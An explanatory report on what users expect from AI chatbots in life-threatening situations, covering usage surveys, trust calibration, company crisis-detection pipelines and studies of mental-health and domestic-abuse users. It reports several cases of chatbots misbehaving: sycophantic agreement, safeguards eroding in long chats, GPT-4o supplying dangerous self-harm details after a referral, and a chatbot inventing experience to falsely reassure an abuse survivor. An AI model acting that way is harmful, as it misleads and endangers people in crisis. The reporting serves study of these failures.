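# What users expect from AI chatbots when lives are at stake, and how to design for it

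## High-stakes use of chatbots and what trust means

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational system offered for any task. It is built on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce written replies. People use these chatbots to look things up, write and work, but also when life or health is in danger. They ask whether a chest pain can wait until morning, write about thoughts of suicide, or ask how to get out of a house where a partner has become violent. Each of these is a high-stakes need, meaning a request where a wrong, late or missing answer could contribute to death or serious injury.

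### How many people ask

*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, from late June 2026. Thirty-four percent used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults used them to work out what was causing their symptoms, 18% to get information they were uncomfortable talking about, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A wrong answer most clearly risks delaying care in the last case, since someone wrongly told that they can wait may well do so. Most of these questions were probably not urgent, but Pew's eight reasons don't distinguish emergencies from routine worries.

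KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of Americans used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in 2024, according to KSYL's *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, an ABC News report from June 2026.

The main figure on suicide comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Dataconomy, 2025), so that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the groups.

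These numbers are rough. OpenAI used its own detection methods and warned that, because these events are so rare, small changes in measurement can shift the result substantially. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs, so it leaves out people who only hint, and it may include some who were in no danger. Multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks. The estimate is still good enough to establish the scale. Neither OpenAI's estimate nor Pew's list of reasons covers people who ask about danger at home.

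The public thinks less well of the practice than its heavy use might suggest. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a companion piece on the same survey, found that 36% of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who use them for support with depression. Only 17% thought the opposite, and a third were unsure. Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support, yet 41% of them thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help with depression, and 23% thought the opposite. People who already use chatbots for health rate the information they get much more favorably, with 47% calling it extremely or very helpful and 5% calling it not too helpful or not helpful at all. People's general opinions of chatbots are therefore a poor guide to what they will do with an answer.

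### Trust, reliance and calibration

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in factories and control rooms, where operators had to decide when to depend on an automated system. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the founding review of the subject, defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent may be a person or a machine. In this sense, trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when they would lose something by being wrong.

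Reliance is what the person then does with the advice, such as calling an ambulance or staying in bed. Reliance does not always match trust. Someone may say they would never trust a chatbot with their health and still follow its answer at three in the morning because nobody else is awake. Trustworthiness is whether the system deserves to be relied on for a given task. A chatbot might be trustworthy for explaining a lab result but not for judging whether a pain is an emergency.

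Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* that trust guides people's reliance on a machine when the machine is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the machine completely. Almost every chatbot user is in this position. Lee and See also named the two ways reliance goes wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation where it is unfit, which researchers now often call overreliance. Disuse is rejecting help that the automation could have given.

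People can trust a chatbot too much or too little when they judge it by its performance on unrelated tasks instead of its record on the problem they have. Suppose a man wakes at two in the morning with a tight chest and an aching jaw, and asks a chatbot whether he can sleep it off. The chatbot wrongly says he has probably strained a muscle, and he trusts it too much, going back to bed because it did a good job on his tax return. If it had instead told him to call an ambulance at once, he might have trusted it too little and ignored the advice because it had recommended a nonexistent restaurant the week before.

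Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's reliability, so that the person follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Matching how often the user follows the system to how often it is right is not enough. Suppose a chatbot answers eight of ten questions correctly, and a user follows eight of the ten answers, chosen at random. On average, that user still follows 1.6 of the two wrong answers and rejects 1.6 of the eight right ones. To do better, the user needs some sign of which answers to doubt.

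*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and treats calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate ideas. Yet experimenters measure both in largely the same way, by making a system better or worse and counting how often people follow it. Such an experiment can show that people follow a better system more often, but the count alone does not show how they felt about the system or why they followed it.

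Chatbot users also lack most of the safeguards that keep an operator's trust well calibrated, such as formal training, standard procedures, certified equipment and clear rules about when a human must step in. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbot users rely instead on cues such as politeness and a pleasing interface, and that their trust is therefore often higher, quicker to form and less well calibrated. KFF found that 56% of people who regularly ask AI about their health are confident that they can tell true from false in the answers, but it did not test whether they can. This finding is consistent with the paper's argument but does not prove it.

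Danger does not automatically make people more careful, either. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), which applies Lee and See's model to language models, lists perceived risk and decision stakes as separate influences on trust. Perceived risk is the harm the user expects, while decision stakes are the actual consequences of the choice. The man with the aching jaw has his life at stake, but if he thinks he has pulled a muscle, he perceives little risk and has little reason to check what the chatbot tells him.

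### The warning from 2021

Researchers described much of this before ChatGPT existed. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie et al., 2021) examined end-to-end ("E2E") chatbots, which learn to converse directly from large collections of human conversation, and identified three dangers. A chatbot might produce harmful content without the user prompting it to. It might go along with something harmful that the user wrote, which is closely related to what people now call sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. Or it might give unsafe advice in a safety-critical situation, which the paper calls the Impostor effect.

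They counted three kinds of situation as safety-critical: requests for medical advice, emergencies (fires, crimes and natural disasters as well as medical ones) and expressions of an intention to self-harm. As an example, they cited an earlier experiment with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, in which a participant asked how a prescribed medicine would fit with plans for a night out. Siri responded by setting an alarm, and the participant, wrongly assuming that Siri could answer medical questions, took the time of the alarm as medical guidance. The experimenters judged that this could have led to death.

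Dinan and colleagues recommended that developers equip chatbots to detect safety-critical situations and respond appropriately, for example by consulting a human expert. They also pointed out that the field was evaluating chatbots mainly on how human and engaging they seemed, and that neither measure accounts for safety. The models they had in mind were far weaker than today's, and their doubts about what such systems could understand are now dated, but their advice to detect the danger first and then bring in a person still applies.

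### What happens when a risky message arrives

Most public information about current practice concerns suicide and self-harm. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), written for Partnership on AI, compares the published policies of six AI companies as of February 2026. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose partners include AI companies, universities and civil society groups. The paper distinguishes the model, which developers train to respond in certain ways; the product, which is everything the user sees around the reply; and the policy, which is the set of rules for automated and human review. A single message can involve all three. At OpenAI and at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, the steps run roughly as follows, some of them at the same time.

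First, the model processes the new message together with the conversation so far, and its training should lead it to detect signs of distress. A classifier, a smaller AI model that only sorts text into categories, may run alongside it. In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic described one that scans active conversations on Claude.ai for possible suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. Under the company's formal protocol, Anthropic may also show crisis resources to a user who wants to help somebody else in distress.

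ChatGPT can answer an ordinary-looking question more carefully because of what the same user wrote in another chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

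Any such detector will raise many false alarms because real cases are rare. Among 100,000 users, suppose 0.15%, or 150, show real signs of suicidal planning. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 135 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so roughly one flag in eight would be right. These error rates are invented, but OpenAI likewise compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. The harm from a false positive depends on what the flag triggers. An unneeded helpline number briefly irritates the user, while an unneeded call to a relative or the police could do much more harm.

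Anthropic shapes its chatbot's written replies through training, which rewards the model for appropriate answers, and through a system prompt, a set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. OpenAI may also change which model answers. In September 2025, the company said it had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason longer before answering, Axios reported in *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

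OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) sets out how ChatGPT should reply to someone who may be at risk of self-harm. ChatGPT should give no instructions for self-harm, acknowledge what the person feels, and steer them towards help. A classifier should block any output that breaks these rules. The reply should also include a referral to a person or human service the user could contact. In the United States this is the 988 crisis line, and in Britain it is the Samaritans.

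Companies agree on referring users to crisis resources but differ on what else a chatbot should do. Saltz and Leibowicz found that Google's policy for Gemini was to redirect high-risk messages to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, whereas OpenAI had ChatGPT offer grounding exercises, which calm a person by turning attention to their immediate surroundings. They found no public policy on this from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* (2026) sorts current responses into six common types, from crisis hotline referrals to therapeutic techniques. It lists as unsolved problems how to judge a person's level of risk and how to tell whether any of these responses works.

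The companies' own tests suggest that chatbots usually respond well when the danger is clear and the conversation is short. Anthropic's three models of late 2025 responded appropriately to between 98.6% and 99.3% of single messages that showed clear risk. In test conversations of several messages, two of those models responded appropriately 86% and 78% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, so that ChatGPT might point to a hotline at first but break its own rules many messages later. Newer models have since replaced these, but defining a good reply remains difficult. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so a high score means that the responses closely match a standard that experts dispute.

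According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a detection system separate from Claude may show a crisis banner next to the reply. The banner offers helplines for the user's region and a tool for writing a safety plan, a short personal guide to getting through a dangerous moment. If the user dismisses the banner, it will not return for about two hours. Anthropic sends nothing about the conversation to the helpline. The banner is therefore a referral rather than a handoff, which would connect the user directly to a human. Anthropic says it prefers to show the banner too often rather than too seldom, which is reasonable when the user can dismiss a false alarm with one click.

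After this point a person may read the message, though usually no one does. In August 2025, OpenAI's human reviewers looked at conversations in which a user seemed to be planning to hurt someone else, and could report an imminent threat to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police at that time, citing privacy. Anthropic has an internal procedure for concerns that reach it by other routes, such as a report from another user.

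The last possible step is an alert, in which the company tells a third party about a user's risk. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that brought in the police or direct human support over self-harm. OpenAI has since added a limited alert for adults. It sends a brief notice to a person the user chose in advance, and only after human review (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026).

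Few of these safeguards would apply to the man with chest pain. The detection systems that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in these documents look for signs of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's also look for psychosis, mania, emotional dependence and threats to others. The documents mention no comparable system for heart attacks or violence at home. Anthropic's help page directs people in medical emergencies or immediate physical danger to the emergency services. For these people, almost everything depends on whether the model recognises the urgency and states it plainly in its reply.

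### Four views of what the chatbot should do

These arrangements reflect a disagreement about what a chatbot should do for a person in danger. One view is that users should decide what the chatbot may discuss with them and what it does when they are in trouble. Another is that a chatbot, because it is not a clinician, should do no more than refer the person to a human service. A third is that the chatbot should stay in the conversation and use it to lead the person to human help. A fourth is that the chatbot's replies are not enough when a life is at risk, and the company should alert another person.

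## How users decide when a chatbot is safe to rely on

One argument for letting users set their own limits with a chatbot is that they know their own situation. A woman who has lived with depression for twenty years can often tell a bad evening from the start of a relapse. She knows which friends will pick up the phone and how much she is willing to tell a chatbot. If the chatbot overrides her choices, she may lose help she was using sensibly. On this view, designers should assume that experienced users are competent and support the limits they already keep.

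The fullest evidence for this view comes from *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026), a study of 20 people in the UK who have mental health conditions and use chatbots for support. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, and screened them with a survey about their diagnoses and which chatbots they had used for mental health support in the past week. The researchers excluded anyone with schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or a similar condition, because episodes of losing touch with reality might have made the accounts less reliable. The eleven men and nine women were aged 21 to 62, and all but one reported depression, anxiety or both. Eighteen used ChatGPT, and sixteen used a chatbot at least once a day.

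Each interview took about an hour. Purohit and Heuer used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers read the transcripts repeatedly, label passages and group the labels into themes, accepting that their own judgement shapes the result. This method is good for studying how people reason but poor for measuring how common a view is, so the counts below show only how many of the 20 interviewees the researchers listed under each theme.

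### Why people turn to a chatbot

The two most common reasons, each given by eleven participants, were that a chatbot is always available and that it does not judge. One participant needed support during a family conflict and faced a wait of four months or more for professional help. In England, the median time between referral and a second contact with community mental health services was 45 days in late 2023, and one patient in ten waited about 251 days or longer, according to official figures that Purohit and Heuer cite.

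Some participants worried less about being judged by a chatbot than by a professional. One felt able to tell ChatGPT things he had kept from a therapist, and another found it easier to raise sexual anxiety with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, than with a doctor. Some also wanted to avoid burdening the people around them. One man whose father had cancer talked to a chatbot every day while supporting him, so as not to add to his father's worries.

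Nine participants used chatbots to make sense of their own thoughts, for instance by asking them to break a worry down into steps. This resembles cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps a client notice and question unhelpful thoughts. Six valued the company, including one who remembered a therapist as a "cold fish" and found ChatGPT friendlier. Five liked setting the pace and choosing the subject. Purohit and Heuer call this an illusion of control, because a person in distress may not steer the conversation anywhere useful, whereas a trained therapist can judge when to stay on a painful subject.

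They still consider using a chatbot rational, given the waiting times. They compare it to an earlier study of migrants in India and the United States, who relied on Google Translate to get medical help and avoid allergic reactions even though they often found its translations inaccurate. The comparison helps explain why people use the chatbot, but it is weaker as a justification. An imperfect service is better than none only if its mistakes do less harm than going without, and if using it does not delay something better. A mistranslated allergy could do more harm than no translation, and a chatbot's reassurance could delay care for someone who would otherwise have called a doctor.

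### Where they draw the line

Participants thought chatbots were suitable for mild to moderate distress, such as everyday worries, intrusive thoughts and loneliness. Nine said that a crisis or severe trauma required a person. One said they would phone a family doctor if they were actively suicidal. Another, a teacher, said, "If it was bad enough, ChatGPT is not the answer," when imagining the sudden death of a child at school.

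Seven participants would not rely on a chatbot for complicated social or emotional situations. Eight said it lacked the depth of a relationship with a therapist, who gets to know a client over months and notices things the client does not say. These limits roughly match what crisis professionals would advise. Purohit and Heuer conclude that users are often more cautious than the public debate suggests.

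They also argue that therapy taught participants when they could rely on ChatGPT. Some used it to go over what a therapist had told them, or continued with counselling and medication while using it. One said that "anybody who has not had therapy should not consult ChatGPT". The explanation is plausible, but all 20 participants had been in therapy, so the study couldn't compare them with people who hadn't, who might make the same judgments.

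Some evidence suggests that people can recognize when a chatbot is not enough without having had mental health treatment. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 adults who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly and were not taking mental health medication. Participants kept diaries for two weeks, gave interviews, and in most cases shared transcripts of their chats. Eleven of them said that vulnerable people also need human support, and named severe depression, schizophrenia or troubling thoughts of self-harm as conditions for which they would not recommend a chatbot. Some may have had therapy in the past, but the researchers did not select them for it.

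### Whether the line holds

Users who say where they would stop relying on a chatbot may not stop there. Most of what participants told Purohit and Heuer about crises concerned what they would do if they were suicidal or felt despair. But in the same interviews, some participants described states not far from a crisis. One did not want to lean on friends and said, "So I was desperate. And that's why I asked chatgpt". Another wanted instant support when in "fight or flight". A third turned to ChatGPT extensively in the months after giving birth, knowing that something was wrong. These participants may not have crossed their own lines, but it is hard to say exactly where those lines would have been.

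*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used a chatbot in a crisis. The researchers recruited them through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit. They defined a crisis as an acute, overwhelming emotional state that disrupts normal functioning and that a person's usual ways of coping cannot manage. In some cases this included suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Respondents described one memorable occasion, why they had turned to a chatbot and what they did afterwards. They mainly did so because they could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening other people.

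Purohit and Heuer's participants gave the same two reasons for using a chatbot in ordinary distress, and both still apply when the distress gets worse. A person who hesitates to bother a friend about a bad day may hesitate even more to tell that friend about suicidal thoughts, and someone who needs help at night still faces a waiting list. The pressures that lead people to use a chatbot therefore also push them past the limit they set for themselves.

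How often this happens is unknown. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed only people who had used a chatbot in a crisis, so they could not measure how many others chose not to. To test whether people keep to the limits they state, researchers would have to follow the same people from ordinary weeks into a crisis, and neither team did.

Both studies also depend on volunteers who already use chatbots. Purohit and Heuer's sample, which required use in the past week, would leave out anyone who had tried a chatbot, found it useless and given up, as well as anyone who had come to serious harm. People with psychotic disorders, whose judgement of their own condition may be least reliable, were deliberately excluded. Samples like these can show that some users set themselves sensible limits and how they explain them, but not what share of users do so or whether the limits were right.

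Some users never deliberately decide whether to rely on a chatbot. Volpato and colleagues report that nine of the 24 people in the diary study slid from practical questions into emotional ones, in one case "accidentally". Eleven described frequent use that had become a habit or a kind of companionship. One of them said that after six months the conversations began more or less automatically, without much thought about the subject. A limit that depends on users considering whether a topic is too serious for a chatbot offers little protection to people who use one out of habit.

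### What users hold back

Participants in the UK interviews also protected themselves by controlling what they shared. One removed identifying details from documents before uploading them. Another avoided telling a whole "intimate life story" but felt safe discussing feelings. A third cautioned people to "always tell them the things that is socially acceptable".

Chatbots make this kind of filtering hard to keep up because they ask for more information. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), a study of how women seek sexual and reproductive health information, ten participants worried about how much intimate data the conversations collect. Some felt that follow-up questions drew more out of them than a search engine would, and that the chat's intimate feel made it easier to share details. The diary study's transcripts are consistent with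 this, since the chatbot asked a personal question within its first three messages in 42 of 75 conversations. Its messages averaged 266 words and the users' averaged 38, although most participants said they were in control.

Withholding information can also harm users. The detection systems at OpenAI and Anthropic rely on what the user writes, so a person who shares only what is socially acceptable may leave out the sentence that would have revealed the danger. Similarly, a man who asks about chest pain without mentioning his heart condition protects his privacy but gets a worse answer. Users therefore need to know which details they can safely leave out, and little in the interviews suggests that they do.

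Their precautions also address only privacy risks. Removing a name limits what a company learns about the user but doesn't prevent bad advice. None of the 20 participants mentioned hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce in confident prose. Purohit and Heuer suggest that participants either encountered no hallucinations or failed to notice them. They find the first explanation surprising, given the error rates measured in other research. The second would be more worrying. Users in the diary study were more alert, as 13 of them worried about misleading or inappropriate replies and 11 had checked the credibility of what the chatbot told them.

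Users take uneven precautions even with their privacy. Purohit and Heuer were struck by how little participants said about what companies might do with their data. Some told a chatbot things they had kept from a therapist, although therapists have a legal duty of confidentiality and ordinary chatbot companies do not. They were apparently more worried about being judged by a person in the room than about a stranger reading the record later.

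### Who should carry the responsibility

Many participants saw safety as their own responsibility. They had chosen to use the chatbot, they decided what to tell it, and they believed they knew when to stop. One participant did not believe in taking personal responsibility and trusted the security measures already in place. Many participants in the diary study similarly thought the user was mainly responsible for a bad outcome, and one reasoned that nobody had forced the person to use the chatbot or advised them to trust it. Volpato and colleagues point out that most of them were picturing a generic user when they answered. They might judge differently if they had received the harmful reply themselves.

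Purohit and Heuer argue that people who need mental health support cannot be expected to decide reliably whether a problem is small enough for a chatbot or serious enough for a professional. They say trained clinicians should make that assessment. They want companies to provide safeguards, and governments, insurers and health systems to make sure that people can get professional care in time. They also want regulators to require clinical trials and monitoring after release, as for medicines and medical devices.

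The participants' argument rests on choice, but a choice justifies holding someone responsible only if they have a real alternative, some understanding of the risk and a clear enough mind to weigh the two. A four-month waiting list removes much of the alternative. Participants didn't mention hallucinations, which suggests they were unaware of part of the risk. One participant herself questioned whether users would have a clear enough mind. She wanted guidelines because someone who is suicidal may not recognise how ill they are.

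Purohit and Heuer's argument has gaps too. They did not test how well participants judged severity, and they describe no case in which a participant misjudged it. They even present limit-setting as a competent and thoughtful way to use a chatbot. Leaving the assessment to clinicians also does not help at two in the morning, when only the user and the chatbot are there to decide whether the user should keep typing or call for help.

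Their conclusion holds despite these objections because it assumes only that some users sometimes misjudge situations where a mistake could be fatal. Even if nine in ten people in serious danger recognise it, the chatbot still needs to detect the danger for the tenth.

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate who decides from who must make the decision safe. A pharmacy lets customers choose their own painkiller, but the manufacturer must still print the maximum dose on the packet. Similarly, users can decide what to talk about, how fast to go and which personal details to leave out, because they know their own preferences best. Whether a situation is life-threatening is a matter of fact, and the person in it can be wrong. The interviews give good support for letting users decide on matters of preference, but no good reason to make the user's judgement of severity the only safeguard.

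### Experience and trust

The first view relies on experienced users, but experience can mean several things. Purohit and Heuer's participants had experience of therapy, which gave them a standard to judge the chatbot by. Experience with chatbots may have quite a different effect.

Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 123 US adults in December 2024 for *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents*. The questions covered trust, fairness and the perceived likelihood of harmful output, on scales from 1 to 5. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people with similar patterns of answers. Five groups fit the answers better on some measures, but the researchers chose three because they were easier to interpret. The scores below are averages.

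| Group | People | Use chatbots more than once a week | Trust in reliability | Perceived risk of misinformation and unhelpful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant skeptics | 37 | 41% | 2.24 | 3.80 |
| Cautious trusters | 42 | 62% | 3.23 | 2.76 |
| Confident adopters | 44 | 75% | 3.19 | 2.16 |

The cautious trusters and the confident adopters trust chatbots about equally but differ in how much risk they see. The cautious trusters are closest to the user described in the first view, who finds chatbots dependable enough to use but still expects them to go wrong at times. But the most frequent users were more likely to be confident adopters, who saw the least risk of any group.

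Tolsdorf and colleagues cannot tell whether regular use builds confidence in chatbots or confident people use them more. Distrust did not stop many skeptics from using chatbots, since four in ten still used one more than once a week. The survey also asked about chatbots in general. One item mentioned false information about important topics such as medicine or the law, but no question asked respondents to imagine an emergency, and they might have answered more carefully if one had.

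In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, a study mainly about gender bias in ChatGPT, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) described specific decisions with something at stake. They interviewed 25 people, mostly in their twenties, between February and September 2024. In one scenario, participants were ill and their doctor was unsure of the diagnosis. Asked whether they would recommend using ChatGPT to help, 17 of the 25 were reluctant. They pointed out that it could not examine a patient or see a rash, and one feared that its persuasive answers might lead doctors to trust it without question. A few would accept it for a first look at minor symptoms, and two might trust it more if developers trained it specifically on medical data.

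The other scenario was a game show in which wrong answers cost money and the player could consult only one source. Thirteen participants preferred search engines, books or online communities, mostly because they could check where the information came from. Six chose ChatGPT for its speed. One of them would use it if they had only ten or twenty seconds to answer.

That last answer matters more for emergencies than the majority's caution. The health scenario includes a doctor, so the patient loses little by refusing the chatbot. In real high-stakes situations, there is often no doctor and very little time, so even a wary person might take the quickest answer. Participants were also imagining their decisions, and the ChatGPT responses they saw during the interviews came from GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models. Better models may have since made people less reluctant.

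Gaba and colleagues also measured trust with a questionnaire before and after each interview. People who rated their expertise in AI higher trusted ChatGPT more, while those who knew more about bias in language models trusted it less. Trust ratings fell after the interview, most clearly among people with a medium knowledge of bias. Spending an hour thinking about the system's faults may have caused the drop, but participants may also have given the answers they thought the interviewers wanted. These findings are tentative because the study had only 25 participants, but they fit the idea that learning how a system fails makes people more careful, whereas using it a lot may not. Wrong answers to most everyday questions have no visible consequences, so a user can go a long time without learning where a chatbot is weak.

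In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, 11% of participants reported consciously adjusting their trust to the stakes. One trusted the information completely when an error was acceptable, and "more like 70-80%" when it had to be correct. It is sensible for users to trust all answers less when the stakes are high, but it doesn't help them identify which answers to doubt.

Warnings may similarly make people less likely to follow correct advice, such as to call an ambulance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on health information, found that telling people about risks lowered their trust on every measure. They thought the chatbot was less competent and less honest, and they were less willing to rely on it, share health information with it or follow its advice. Participants also rated the chatbot's general qualities above their own willingness to act on what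 it told them, so they were already somewhat cautious about using it for health.

### Danger at home, sudden illness and disasters

Most of this evidence concerns mental health. Of the other high-stakes needs, domestic abuse has the best research on what people expect, though much of it concerns purpose-built chatbots. The largest study, *From needs assessment to usability testing* (2025), reports on interviews with 80 women who had survived domestic violence in Austria, Finland, France, Germany and Spain. The interviews helped shape AinoAid, a chatbot that draws its answers from material written by specialists in domestic violence.

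Very few of the women had used a chatbot before, and most still preferred human contact. But they were open to using one, especially early on, when a woman is trying to work out whether what is happening to her counts as violence and where she could go. Like the participants in the UK interviews, they valued that a machine cannot judge them. One said that victims quickly sense a listener's frustration, and may start to defend the abuser if the listener blames him.

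These women set stricter conditions than the mental health users did. They wanted complete anonymity, no traces on the device and only verified information. Some feared that the chatbot would not recognise acute danger, and several asked for an emergency function, such as a button to connect them immediately to the police, a hospital or a shelter. One suggested that the chatbot pass the conversation to a professional if the woman agreed. Because the women wanted control and a handoff to a person, the first view is incomplete even as an account of what users ask for.

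The researchers recruited mainly through victim support associations, so many of the women had already found help. The women were also describing a service they would like to see, and may expect something different from ChatGPT. In *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, Lombard, Butterby and colleagues (2025) also judged a dedicated chatbot promising, but warned that it could do harm if survivors used it instead of other support.

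In an abusive home, leaving out a name doesn't help if a partner picks up the phone and reads the chat. Most AI tools also store what people tell them and sometimes share it, according to *The Safety Net Survivor's Guide to AI*, from the US National Network to End Domestic Violence. Specialised services are not automatically safer. A review cited in *Same violence, different answer* (2026) found that 16 of 36 domestic violence chatbots had no privacy policy. Such worries can put people off. In *Would You Trust an AI Chatbot?* (Gundaveni and Kutar, 2026), a survey of 53 people about chatbot support for cyberstalking, those with greater privacy concerns trusted the chatbot less and thought it less useful.

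Letting users set a chatbot's limits also fails to protect their freedom when an abuser controls their choices. *Same violence, different answer* describes a woman who has stopped arguing with her partner and asks a general-purpose chatbot to draft the letter he expects from her. In it she is to apologise for refusing him, accept the blame and promise to keep her phone's location switched on. She has not mentioned danger or asked for any other help. A chatbot that does only what she asks will write a good letter and help her partner to control her.

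Survivors may also get false comfort when they do describe the danger. One participant in the diary study had cut off contact with an abusive relative and feared being found. The chatbot, which had no such experience, replied that it had seen many people in this situation and that none of them had been found or harassed by their abusers. A frightened person could hardly have known that this reassurance was worthless. Volpato and colleagues quote the exchange as an example of the confident tone they saw in the chats of 11 participants.

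Some survivors of abuse may read a language model's answers without ever deciding to consult a chatbot. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) notes that search engines and online forums, where survivors usually look for help, now include answers written by language models. A person who would never ask ChatGPT about a violent partner may still read such an answer at the top of a search page, without having decided how far to rely on it.

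There is much less evidence on what users expect during sudden illness, and the diagnosis scenario from Gaba and colleagues is about the closest available. There appears to be no comparable study of fires, floods or other disasters. Applying findings from mental health to these emergencies would be risky. The people Purohit and Heuer interviewed had lived with their conditions, discussed them with therapists and had time to work out what a chatbot was good for. Someone having a first heart attack has done none of this and may have only minutes to decide.

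## Refer and stop, or stay and lead the person to human help

Because some people misjudge how much danger they are in, a chatbot needs a way to respond when it detects a crisis that the user hasn't asked it to handle. The most cautious response is to refer the person to help and then decline to discuss the crisis further. The alternative is to keep talking with the person in order to lead them to human help. Most people who have argued over this choice had mental health crises in mind, and their arguments apply less well to a heart attack or a violent partner.

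### The case for referring and stopping

A clinician can do things in a crisis that a chatbot cannot. If a man tells his therapist that he means to kill himself tonight, she can see his face, hear his voice, draw on what she knows of his history, and try to get him into hospital. She may also have to answer to a licensing board if she handles it badly. A chatbot has little more than his words to go on, can't stay with him in person until help comes, and has no licence that a board could revoke.

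This difference is central to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025). The association points out that licensed professionals follow a code of ethics, have clinical training and must report potential harm. It sees no consensus that chatbots have the abilities mental health care requires, such as assessing risk, reading non-verbal cues and knowing the limits of their own knowledge. It calls their ability to manage a crisis "limited and unpredictable", and warns that relying solely on an app in an emergency can be dangerous. In its view, a chatbot may supplement treatment by a professional but should not replace it.

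The association also worries about sycophancy. Therapists support their clients but also challenge them, and they would want to challenge a suicidal person's conviction that nothing will ever improve. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users may strengthen that conviction.

Psychologists report seeing some of these harms. The association surveyed more than 1,200 of them in April 2026, and 35% had patients who used AI as an extra therapist, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. Among psychologists whose patients used it for therapy or companionship, more than a third reported some dependency on the chatbot, and 15% reported delusional thinking associated with its use. These are shares of psychologists, so they don't show how many patients were harmed. Patients in therapy also differ from the many users who have no therapist to notice a problem.

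The number of people involved strengthens the case for caution. If one in a hundred of the roughly 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's estimate received a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people a week. A company can check a fixed referral message in advance, but not every reply a chatbot might write in an open conversation.

### How models compared with therapists

The best-known experiment behind this view is in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025). The researchers drew 17 features of good care from ten guidelines and therapy manuals that major US and British health bodies publish or recommend. These features include treating clients equally, not going along with delusions and getting a client into hospital when necessary.

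They then wrote ten test messages, two for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, delusions, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. Each message had its own yes-or-no question for judging the reply. In one, the writer believed they were dead, and an appropriate reply had to tell them they were probably alive. The researchers sent the messages to the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and to four of Meta's Llama models. They sent the messages alone and also partway through transcripts of real therapy sessions. They also gave the models a system prompt summarising the guidelines, so that each would perform as well as it could.

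GPT-4o and the newer Llama models responded appropriately less than 80% of the time, while 16 human therapists did so 93% of the time. The models responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts about 80% of the time, but GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did so for delusions only about 45% of the time. Five therapy chatbots then available to the public responded appropriately about half the time, though this is based on only ten replies from each.

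In one reply to a suicidal message, GPT-4o advised the person to contact a mental health professional, then gave them the dangerous information they had asked for. The referral did not make the rest of the reply safe, and a chatbot that sent only the referral could not have made this mistake.

Moore and colleagues also tested for prejudice. They gave the models short descriptions of fictional people with depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence and asked, for example, whether the model would be willing to work closely with the person. GPT-4o gave a stigmatising answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. The researchers acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model treats a user in conversation. If they do, the risk is greatest for people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, because most of the models showed more stigma towards them than towards people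 with depression.

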